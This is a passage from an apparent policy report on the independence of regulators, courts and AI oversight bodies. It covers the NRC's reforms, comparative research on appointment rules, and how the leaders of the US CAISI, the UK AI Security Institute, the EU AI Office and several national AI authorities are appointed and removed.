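The government's case rests mainly on figures in its May 2025 order. Between 1954 and 1978, according to the order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that were later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. The government blames the NRC for trying to protect people from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the drawbacks of having less nuclear power, and for charging applicants by the hour for slow reviews. It also criticises the assumption behind the commission's safety limits that every dose of radiation does some harm.

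Those figures are weak evidence that the regulator was the main obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors, but their owners completed only the two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They abandoned or never started the other twelve, mostly because of costs, cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity. The earlier period also included years when one agency both promoted and licensed reactors, so the faster pace then could reflect efficiency or lax review. Even so, long reviews and hourly fees were real burdens, and members of both parties voted for the 2024 law meant to reduce them.

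The commission has since sped up. In March 2026 it finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors 21 months ahead of the legal deadline. On 9 November it met its 18-month schedule for issuing a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the third advanced project it had cleared that year, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*. Dow has not committed to building the plant, and operating it would need a separate licence.

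This record does not show that the dismissal or the White House reviews made licensing faster. Congress had begun the reforms in 2019, and staff and applicants had been preparing for them. White House review delayed at least one rule, for fusion reactors, by months.

Critics of the changes worry that a faster regulator may miss safety problems. Allison Macfarlane, another former chair, argues that the loss of independence makes dangerous design flaws more likely to go unnoticed. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the commission has to judge safety without regard to the industry's finances. Burns is less critical and has defended an agreement to fast-track designs that the Energy Department has already reviewed.

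The commission's capacity to find problems has shrunk. More than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff left in 2025, according to testimony by Crowell that Geiger cites. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commission has also approved cutting resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent and for security inspections by 50 percent. The law firm notes that US plants have a good safety record, so some inspections may have been unnecessary. In November 2026 the commission also limited its independent committee of safety experts to reviewing new designs and other major safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chair supported the change.

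Two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked Nieh in September how the NRC would know if the changes had gone too far. In their letter, they counted 27 rulemakings and asked for the thresholds at which the commission would restore a requirement it had removed (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Setting such thresholds in advance would be useful, because a reactor approved in 2026 may run for decades before a design flaw causes an accident.

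### Very little data

There are no studies of nuclear regulators comparable to those of central bank governors, because only about thirty countries operate nuclear power plants and accidents are so rare that a regulator can be weak for decades without one. Research on nuclear regulators' independence consists mostly of case studies, which tend to cover the regulators that got into trouble.

Geiger's review of all 42 NRC commissioners is one of the few systematic records, and it covers only one agency. Of the ten commissioners who left from 2010 onward, eight left before their terms ended, seven of them by resigning. Fourteen of the 20 who joined since 1996 had a background in federal politics, compared with roughly a fifth in the early decades. Geiger cautions that nobody has linked any of these characteristics to commissioners' performance, because no objective measure of performance exists.

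The record allows a rough version of the test that Hanretty applied to broadcasters, which measures how often the leader changes soon after the government does. The US presidency has changed parties eight times since the NRC opened. In 1981, 2009, 2017 and 2025 the new president soon demoted the sitting chair, and in 2021 the chair resigned on the day Biden took office. Each of the last four changes of party brought a new chair within months, but in 1993 and 2001 the old chair stayed for more than two years.

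## Which procedures go with independence at regulators and courts

We cannot separate the effect of appointment rules from the effects of other conditions in a country by looking at one commission's record. Studies that compare many agencies or courts are better suited to this, but their findings seem to conflict. Some find that strong laws protect officials from politicians, while others find that strong laws attract officials with party ties.

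### Who keeps the job

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) traces the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies that regulate fields such as energy, financial markets and food safety in 17 Western European countries. It measures actual independence much as Hanretty did for broadcasters.

Agencies with stronger statutes were less likely to get a new chief executive soon after a change of government. On average, 9 percent of changes of government brought a new chief executive within six months. The estimates imply about 5 percent for an agency whose statute scores one standard deviation higher (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its chief executives would also last roughly 5.9 years instead of 5.3, although the link between statute and tenure is only marginally significant.

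These results depend on the statistical adjustments. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03, and the link appears only after Hanretty and Koop adjust for other differences between countries, above all in the rule of law. A likely reason is that countries with a weaker rule of law write stronger statutes for their agencies, a pattern that Ennser-Jedenastik later found in a similar sample. If so, the adjustment is right, but a finding that appears only after adjustment is less secure than one visible in the raw data. The link also falls just short of significance, even at the 10 percent level, if the window after a change of government is nine or twelve months instead of six.

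The rule of law matters about twice as much as the statute. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, goes with a rise of about 0.5 on the combined independence measure, compared with 0.2 for the statute. In 2004 a new Greek government replaced the entire board of the country's financial markets regulator. Hanretty and Koop calculate that Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and give that regulator one of the three strongest statutes in the sample to make it as independent as its German counterpart.

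Few governments dismissed anyone. In the largest group of political exits that Hanretty and Koop describe, the government chose not to reappoint the chief executive. Abel Mateus, the head of Portugal's competition authority, lost his post this way after quarrelling with ministers over his tough treatment of former state-owned utilities, and a rule against dismissal would not have helped him.

### Who gets the job

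*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) looks at the start of the term instead. It covers about 700 chief executives, deputies and board members who joined more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. Appointees counted as government allies if, for example, they had held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate or worked for its politicians.

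In the fifth of the sample with the weakest legal protection, 14 percent of appointees had ties to a governing party. The share was around 20 percent in the three middle fifths and 35 percent in the fifth with the strongest protection. Adjusted for the agency's size, age, country and other factors, the estimated chance of appointing a government ally rises from 3 percent at an agency with no legal protection to 26 percent at the best-protected one.

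Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation resembles the seesaw effect that Ioannidou and colleagues describe at central banks. But countries with a lot of patronage might also write stronger laws to reassure investors. Adjusting for country partly addresses this problem, since the pattern also holds between agencies in the same country.

A party tie is only a rough sign of loyalty. Half of the appointees in Austria had ties to a governing party, while none in Denmark or Finland did. Some of the Austrians were presumably good regulators who joined a party because people in their line of work usually do.

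### Judges and combinations of rules

Earlier studies of courts reached conflicting conclusions about whether constitutional protections for judges have any effect. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, re-examined the question with a larger dataset and found that the rules on selecting and removing judges are the only formal protections that make judges more independent in practice, and that these rules work in combination.

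This makes sense if a government needs only one way to control an institution. It has little need to threaten judges it can choose itself, and if it can dismiss officials, it can replace appointees it regrets choosing, as at Turkey's central bank.

A study that adds up points for each rule will give misleading results for such a combination. Suppose judges score 0.7 for actual independence where the law protects both selection and removal, and 0.4 everywhere else. If each of the four groups has the same number of countries, comparing countries with and without each rule would suggest that each adds 0.15. But a country that adopted only one rule would gain nothing, while adopting both would add 0.3.

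### Staying in office and getting in

A strong law could both protect people in office and attract loyalists, since these are different outcomes. What a study finds depends on what it counts, as a dispute in Portugal shows. In December 2006 the government limited a rise in electricity network charges to 6 percent, although the energy regulator had proposed up to 16 percent. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest. Two weeks later the government appointed Vítor Santos, an economics professor who had been a state secretary in earlier Socialist governments. A count of exits after a change of government would exclude this case, since no new government had just taken office. A turnover rate would include the resignation but not Santos's background, and a study of party ties would cover only his background.

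The Portuguese case comes from Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control*, which covers about 300 agency heads in the same 16 countries. At an agency with average legal protection, a head with ties to an opposition party was 3.8 times as likely to lose the job after one year as a head with no party ties. After three years the ratio was 1.7, and after five years the difference had disappeared. At well-protected agencies, opposition ties did not raise the risk of losing the job. Ties to a governing party made little difference anywhere.

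So the law did protect people whom the government had reason to remove, though the sample is small: only 32 of the heads had opposition ties when they were appointed. Among all agency heads, strong protection went with a higher risk of removal in the first few years and a lower risk only after about six and a half years. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that the best-protected agencies may attract more scrutiny at first.

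Together, the findings are less worrying than the 35 percent figure alone. Suppose two parties alternate in power every four years. Under a weak law, each new government replaces all the agency heads, and 14 percent of its choices are allies. Under a strong law, heads serve eight years, each government fills half of the posts when it takes office, and 35 percent of its choices are allies. Those allies spend half their terms under the other party, so at any moment about 17.5 percent of the heads have ties to the government and another 17.5 percent to the opposition. The strong law produces many more partisans, but only slightly more allies of whoever is in power. This holds only if power changes hands. Under a government that lasts sixteen years, like Hungary's until 2026, the share of allies would reach 35 percent.

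Among agency heads alone, however, Ennser-Jedenastik found no clear link between legal protection and party ties at the time of appointment. Government allies made up 20 percent of heads at agencies with weak protection, 29 percent with moderate protection and 23 percent with strong protection. The link in the larger study may therefore come mostly from deputies and board members. This is odd if ministers appoint allies to gain control, because the top job gives the most control, and the larger study found allies more often in that job than in other posts.

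### What each index contains

The indices also differ in what they cover. Hanretty and Koop's includes the agency's budget, staffing and reporting duties as well as its leaders' terms, but not who appoints them. *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence* (2011), their study of 175 agencies worldwide, had found that some standard questions, including the appointment method, did not fit with the rest. When parliament rather than a minister chooses an agency's head, the agency is not consistently more independent by law in other respects. Ennser-Jedenastik's 2016 index does include the appointing body, along with term length and rules on reappointment, dismissal and holding other offices.

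These differences do not explain the conflict. Hanretty and Koop found the same factors significant when they repeated their analysis with the older index that Ennser-Jedenastik's measure comes from. Ennser-Jedenastik also tried a broader index and got similar results.

A more serious problem is that every index combines several rules into one score. Ennser-Jedenastik's gives an agency a higher score if parliament appoints its leaders. But when a parliament fills a whole board, the parties often share out the seats, as Hanretty found at broadcasters. A law can therefore earn a high score for a rule that brings in partisans, even though its limits on dismissal do no harm. This would also explain why the link between high scores and party ties appears in samples that include board members but not in samples of agency heads alone. Nobody has tested this directly, though it would be fairly easy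 with existing data.

### Courts, press and coalition partners

The same law may work differently depending on how much scrutiny the government faces. Hayo and Voigt (2024), in *Judicial Independence*, used worldwide data from 1950 to 2018 to compare judges' independence under the constitution with their independence in practice. Judges very often had less independence than the constitution guaranteed. The gap was smaller in countries with more veto holders, a freer press and more democracy, and larger in those with more corruption.

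Melton and Ginsburg, by contrast, found that selection and removal rules had the strongest effect in authoritarian regimes and in countries with checks on the executive. The two results are compatible. In an established democracy, judges may be independent regardless of the written rules, so better rules add little. Authoritarian regimes have more room for improvement, and a good rule can make their judges more independent while still leaving them far short of the independence set out in the constitution.

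At regulators, outside checks seem to help people stay in office more than they influence who gets appointed. Hanretty and Koop found that chief executives were less likely to leave after a change of government where more parties had to agree before the government could act. Ennser-Jedenastik found that similar constraints made no difference to the share of government allies among new appointees, and that the rule of law had a clear effect in only one of two versions of the analysis. A court can overturn an unlawful dismissal and newspapers can report it, but appointing an ally with decent qualifications is usually legal.

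The difference between getting into office and staying there therefore explains most of the apparent conflict, and outside checks widen that difference. It is unclear whether appointing allies makes an agency worse at its job. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016), the one broad test of performance, compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found better work at those with more formal independence. But this may simply be because well-run countries have both good laws and good regulators.

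### Reforms that changed who chooses or how long

Reforms that change one rule and leave the rest of the system alone avoid the problem of mixed indices, and courts provide the best examples.

In 2010 Pakistan took the appointment of senior judges away from the president and gave it to other judges. *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges* (Mehmood 2022) estimates the effect using the judges' mandatory retirement age. Courts with more judges close to retirement replaced the president's appointees sooner with judges chosen by their peers. The judges' ages were unrelated to the reform, so differences that emerged between these courts probably came from the new procedure. An early version of the paper reports a significant fall in rulings for the government. The 2021 draft estimates that presidential appointment had led the government to seize additional land worth 0.14 percent of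 GDP every year.

In *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, Hashimoto, Park and Wu reran the analysis and found no serious errors. Their rerun checks the calculations but cannot settle what the reform changed. In *Judicial Appointments in Pakistan*, Ijaz writes that judges already dominated appointments before 2010, and that later laws and rulings restored their dominance after the reform tried to give parliament a role. If Ijaz is right, the president had less discretion to lose than Mehmood's account implies, and something else may have caused part of the effect.

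The European Court of Human Rights changed its judges' terms in the same year, from six years with possible reappointment to a single nine-year term. Each member state has one judge, who always sits in cases against that state, so governments could easily see how their own judge behaved. Stiansen (2022) found in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* that ending reappointment significantly reduced judges' tendency to favour the state that had nominated them. In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig reports that judges on the new terms wrote more separate opinions criticising their own state and fewer defending it. Because the reform also lengthened terms, the studies cannot entirely separate the effects of the two changes, but the loss of reappointment is the more likely cause.

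Evidence from the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges can still be reappointed, is more favourable to renewable terms. *Shaping the Bench* examined every potential reappointment there. Governments dropped some judges for their ideology, even though the court keeps individual votes secret. But they also wanted judges who influenced the case law, and they assessed this partly by whether a judge's colleagues had elected them to important positions. Reappointment rates stayed high, and *Shaping the Bench* concludes that renewable terms may do less harm to independence than people think.

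That conclusion seems too generous. The study measures whom governments reappoint, but a judge who knows that ideology affects reappointment has a reason to be careful long before the decision. Stiansen's comparison tests for this effect more directly. *Shaping the Bench* does suggest that giving governments a professional assessment they did not write would be a useful safeguard for bodies that keep renewable terms.

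### Grading the procedures

The grades in the table show how strong the evidence is that each procedure goes with independence. No procedure is graded "strong", which would require several studies that isolate the procedure's effect and agree. A plural council here means a board whose members come from several parties, appointers or social groups.

| Procedure | Direction | Strength of evidence | Basis and gaps |
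|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of a second body | Unclear | Weak | Hanretty and Koop link veto holders in the political system to safer agency heads, but Ennser-Jedenastik finds no fewer party ties. Neither tests consent to appointments directly. |
| Selection panel | Towards independence | Weak to moderate | Mehmood's study of Pakistan, where judges chose judges. No comparable evidence on panels that only shortlist. |
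| Long single term | Towards independence | Moderate | Stiansen and Molbæk-Steensig, both on one court. No comparable evidence on regulators. |
| Staggering | Delays a new government's majority | None on independence | US service records show the delay. They do not show whether staggered boards decide differently. |
| Party limit | Brings in political opponents | Moderate on who is appointed, none on decisions | US commissions only, mainly since the 1990s. |
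| For-cause removal | Protects people in office; may attract government allies | Moderate on protection, weak on attracting allies | Comes from indices that mix it with other rules. Melton and Ginsburg find that removal rules need good selection rules beside them. |
| Plural council | Makes control by one party harder; brings in more partisans | Weak | Broadcasters' boards in six countries, plus individual cases. No large study of regulators. |

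## How AI safety institutes and AI regulators get their leaders

Few of these procedures apply to AI oversight bodies. Most of their heads are officials in a ministry or government agency, with no fixed term, and no second body has to consent to their appointment. The US centre shows how much a government can change in about a year and a half under such rules.

### Two new names

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, came from the Biden White House, where she had advised on economic policy. She would fail the executive ties criterion that Ioannidou and colleagues apply to central bank governors, so choosing someone close to the president was already a practice before Trump's return. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic.

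In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would be industry's main contact in government for testing AI. Lutnick also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That job is hard to combine with testing, because an evaluator who finds a serious flaw in an American model gives foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

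Lutnick rewrote the centre's mandate and did not need to change who ran it, so no step in the appointment chain failed here. In autumn 2026 the centre took a second new name, CAISSI, which reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Little else seems to have changed, since NIST lists the same six tasks as Lutnick did, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

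The centre's superiors were in a weak position to defend it in 2025. Craig Burkhardt, who presented Lutnick's plan to NIST's advisory committee that June, was only the acting director of NIST. In *NIST Announcements*, Burkhardt (2025) listed seven leadership changes below him, six of them acting appointments.

### Burns and Fall

Accounts differ on whether Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had already become director when he lost the job in April 2026. According to Mitchell, the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the government asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he was removed four days into his tenure.

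Depending on whether Burns had started, the government either withdrew its choice at the nomination step or used at-will removal. Neither required the agreement of anyone outside the executive. An official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction, while a spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership". If the Post is right, the White House could also veto the choice, although no written rule gave it that power.

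The search step probably failed too. Burns's work for Anthropic was public knowledge, and the company was already in open dispute with the administration. The government could reasonably have decided that nobody should go straight from an AI company to testing that company's models. But it would have been fairer to decide this before offering him the job, and to apply the same rule to people from every AI company.

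Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. When he resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary. But in April the Commerce Department had given Mitchell a statement that called Fall the "next Director" and did not indicate that the appointment was temporary. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that public reporting indicated the White House had abruptly ousted both men, and asked Lutnick to justify their removal.

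Fall may have left on schedule, under pressure or for reasons of his own. The weakness in the appointment procedure was that the department never published a term. If it had announced a six-month appointment in April, outsiders would know that he left early.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Republican senator Budd (2026), it directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

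A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

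A serious argument for some secrecy is that a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack may help an attacker. The argument is weaker for a short summary of how a model performed. Budd accepted the need to protect national security but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its public reports on security flaws in Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid them.

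The centre still published some work. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, five weeks after the reported order. It found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable one with freely downloadable weights at its release, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. Khanna also cites an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, that the centre carried out with Britain's institute the same month. In late 2026 NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

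Both July assessments concern foreign models, whose weaknesses an American government has little reason to hide. Even there, Khanna complained of a gap. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", but the centre's latest evaluations reportedly left this out. Outsiders can easily miss such a gap when the centre is still publishing reports.

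Officials gave the order directly to the centre, so it did not depend on any appointment. But Fall, who then ran the centre, was badly placed to resist. He had the job because the government had dropped his predecessor about seven weeks earlier, and it could dismiss him just as easily.

A government can also ignore an AI testing body's results without interfering with the body itself. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and that his staff seem to have tested it days before the government used export controls to force it offline. The tests appear to have had little influence on that decision, which was contested by the treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff, business leaders and others. A better appointment procedure would not have given the centre a place in those discussions.

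### An acting head and the White House

After Fall left, the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. The Senate had confirmed him two months earlier, on 18 May, for a different job, as director of NIST and under secretary of commerce, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). He took the oath on 30 June. He is an engineer who has worked on microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, so his background suits NIST as a whole better than it suits AI testing.

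This is a failure at the vacancy step. No rule set a deadline for naming a permanent director, and the centre still had none in November. One advantage of Raman holding two jobs is that his rank may give him better access to the commerce secretary than a lower-ranking director would have. But he could lose both jobs if he displeased the president.

In October the White House sought a more direct role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

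Reuters also reports a claim by a senior Commerce official that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns lost the job. If the claim is right, the order to stop publishing came partly from a man Lutnick had already asked to help run the centre.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might change or tone down findings to please the tech industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

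The second view has some merit, given how little influence the centre had over the Mythos decision, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. But an informal reporting line is hard for Congress to examine, because there may be no document setting out who can give which instructions. It also makes the choice of director less important. By October at least five people had some say over the centre's work: Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios, Cairncross and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Trump had just put Clayton in charge of AI policy and of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

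### What the House bill would change

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would establish the centre in law within NIST. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, to appoint the director within three months of the law taking effect. The director would need the experience and qualifications to do the job.

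The draft contains no other safeguards on the appointment. It does not require an open search or the Senate's consent, set a term, limit dismissal, or specify who runs the centre if the post is empty. The government could have treated Burns, Fall and Raman as it did without breaking this law. The three-month deadline would put some pressure on the government to make the first appointment, but it does not apply to later vacancies, and the draft sets no consequence for missing it.

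The bill would help more with the problems that did not involve appointments. The director could publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so an official who wanted to suppress one would have to persuade or replace the director. Companies would still have some control over publication, because the centre would need their consent to reveal information they had supplied. The White House would also have to include the director in any interagency discussions of AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. With those rights, Fall would at least have been included in the discussions when officials were arguing over Mythos.

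Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence. It seems a statute would protect the centre's existence and tasks, which a commerce secretary could no longer change with a press release, but not its director. Under the draft, this protection would also expire five years after the law takes effect.

The committee focused more on funding than on the director's independence. The draft authorises $20 million a year and lets the department hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed the cap on experts. None of the committee's listed amendments deals with how the director is appointed or removed.

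### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute has hardly any more legal protection. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no statute of its own and no power to regulate companies. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not work on bias or free speech. Lutnick did much the same to the American institute four months later. Kyle had promised in 2024 to make the UK institute a separate body with a legal basis, but it is still part of his old department.

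The difference lies in how Britain hires officials. By law, most civil servants get their posts on merit after fair and open competition, and an independent commission oversees the process. Ministers do not normally hire or dismiss them. A minister who disliked the institute's director could press senior officials to move them, but could not simply announce a replacement, as the Commerce Department did with Burns. The law covers the civil service as a whole, so it would also protect a new institute without rules of its own.

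The requirement for open competition has exceptions. Governments can bring in outsiders for special roles, as Rishi Sunak's did in 2023 when it picked the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became Britain's AI safety institute. They can also fill posts temporarily. Transformer reports that the institute got an interim director in September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

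The institute also has close ties to the head of government, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. Such ties aren't enough to prove political capture. If they were, Britain's institute would look as captured as the American one. One difference is that Leung's two roles are public, so anyone who suspects that she softened a finding knows whom to ask about it.

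Britain's institute seems to have had more effect on companies than CAISI. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. The difference may be due more to money than to leadership. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. ABC News reports that the budget is eight times as large, probably because it counts only the $10 million that Congress provides CAISI, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

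Japan and South Korea keep their AI safety institutes at a greater distance from ministers. Japan's institute belongs to a public agency that promotes information technology, and its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance company Sompo. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the science minister a legal basis for running the institute, but focuses on the institute's tasks rather than on protecting its head. A research organisation between the minister and the institute may discourage casual interference, but a minister who controls the budget can still interfere.

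### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has far more power than the American and British institutes. It supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission created the office in 2024 as part of its own technology department rather than as a separate agency, and Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official who already worked on AI there, became its first head.

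The commissioners jointly appoint senior officials like Sioli after an internal committee has assessed the candidates. They normally move these officials to another post after about five years, and can do so earlier if they think the Commission's work requires it. No parliament or national government has to consent.

The head of the European AI Office answers to the Commission and is fairly well protected from any one government, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. The head is much less protected from the Commission itself, which also negotiates with the United States over trade and wants European AI companies to grow. A commissioner who feared American tariffs could ask the office to slow an investigation without replacing anyone. The office also runs programmes that promote European AI, so it lacks the separation between regulation and promotion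 that international rules require of nuclear regulators.

### Article 70 in three countries

National authorities enforce most of the rest of the EU's AI Act. Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one authority that supervises AI products on the market and one that approves the organisations that certify them. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The article does not specify who appoints their leaders, how long they serve or when a government may dismiss them.

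EU lawmakers had already written stricter rules for data protection authorities, whose members serve for at least four years. A government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The AI Act applies the same standard to the bodies that oversee a few sensitive uses of AI, including some by police, border officials and courts. For most other uses, a state can name an agency that answers to a minister and still argue that it complies. Spain, Italy and Germany interpret the duty differently.

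Spain set up an agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU AI Act was final. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a senior government official, is the agency's president and chairs its governing council. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. A politician responsible for promoting AI therefore proposes who will supervise it. The director may well act impartially, but the procedure does not prevent the government from choosing someone who would not.

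Italy gave its National Cybersecurity Agency the main role in supervising AI in a 2025 law. After a cabinet discussion, the prime minister appoints the agency's head for up to four years and can revoke the appointment. The agency's first head, Roberto Baldoni, took office under Mario Draghi in 2021 and resigned in March 2023, less than five months after Giorgia Meloni became prime minister. Hanretty's vulnerability measure would count this as a political change, although it cannot show why Baldoni left.

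In February 2026, Germany's government proposed giving most AI oversight to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates energy and telecoms. An advisory council of federal and state politicians proposes the agency's president, but the government makes the final decision. The president normally serves five years, with one possible extension, and the government can dismiss them only for an important reason. For sensitive uses of AI, the bill would create a chamber inside the agency that takes no instructions from ministers.

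This is the strongest protection of the three, but it does not keep party politicians out. Klaus Müller, who became president of the agency in 2022 under a Green economy minister, had been a Green minister in the state of Schleswig-Holstein. He also had strong credentials, having led Germany's main consumer organisation for almost eight years.

Article 70 may prove hard to enforce. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had given the same agency too little independence in energy regulation, but in that case the court could compare German law with the detailed requirements for independent regulators in EU energy law. If the Commission challenged Spain or Italy over AI, it would have to base its case mostly on one general sentence in Article 70.

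### Two panels of scientists

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI companies, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. If they believe that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a formal alert, and the Commission then decides how to respond.

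The ban on instructions is stricter than any protection the head of the AI Office has. But the Commission chooses the experts and renews their terms, and their alerts may be inconvenient for it, so an expert who wants to keep the role has some reason not to send too many. The risk is smaller than for a full-time regulator, because most experts will have another job to return to.

The United Nations (UN) uses a two-stage procedure. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the science of AI, and more than 2,600 people applied. The secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 people, with no more than two from the same country or organisation and no UN employees. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

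The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, so the objection was mainly to the panel's existence. Two of the members are American academics.

Because the assembly votes on a complete list, a government that dislikes one scientist has to accept or reject all 40. This makes it hard to exclude an individual for political reasons, but it gives the secretary-general's office great influence over who is chosen. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will draw up the next list.

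The table compares the formal rules for these bodies. "Nobody" in the veto column means no one outside the appointing government or institution can reject the choice.

| Body and post | Appointer | Veto holder | Term | Removal rule | Host ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI, director | Commerce Department | Nobody | None | At will | Commerce |
| The same post under the House bill | Commerce secretary, through the head of NIST | Nobody | None | None stated | Commerce |
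| UK AI Security Institute, director | Civil service | Nobody | None fixed | Civil service employment rules | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| EU AI Office, head | European Commission | Nobody | None fixed; usually about five years | EU staff rules | The Commission's technology department |
| EU scientific panel, members | European Commission | Nobody | 2 years, renewable | Set by the Commission | None; advises the AI Office |
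| Spain's AESIA, director | Governing council, on its president's proposal | Nobody | None fixed | Governing council may dismiss | Digital Transformation |
| Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, head | Prime minister | Nobody | Up to 4 years, extendable by up to 4 | Prime minister may revoke | Prime minister's office |
| Germany's Federal Network Agency, president | Federal government | Nobody; an advisory council proposes candidates | Normally 5 years, one extension | Important reason | Economy |
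| UN scientific panel, members | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | General Assembly, for the whole list | 3 years | None specified | None |

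## Who appoints the boards of AI companies

An AI company's own board chooses who runs the company, not any of the public bodies in that table. The board can dismiss the chief executive and can usually stop the release of a model. A government that wanted a dangerous model on the market could therefore put pressure on the board instead of the safety testers.

### Ordinary boards and three threats

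At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually every year and with one vote per share, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. The board normally nominates one candidate for each seat, so shareholders approve a list unless an investor pays for a rival campaign. Under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally dismiss a director without giving a reason. If the board has staggered terms, they need cause by default.

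Microsoft builds its own AI models and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its shareholders elect every director each year, with one vote per share, and no shareholder holds close to a majority.

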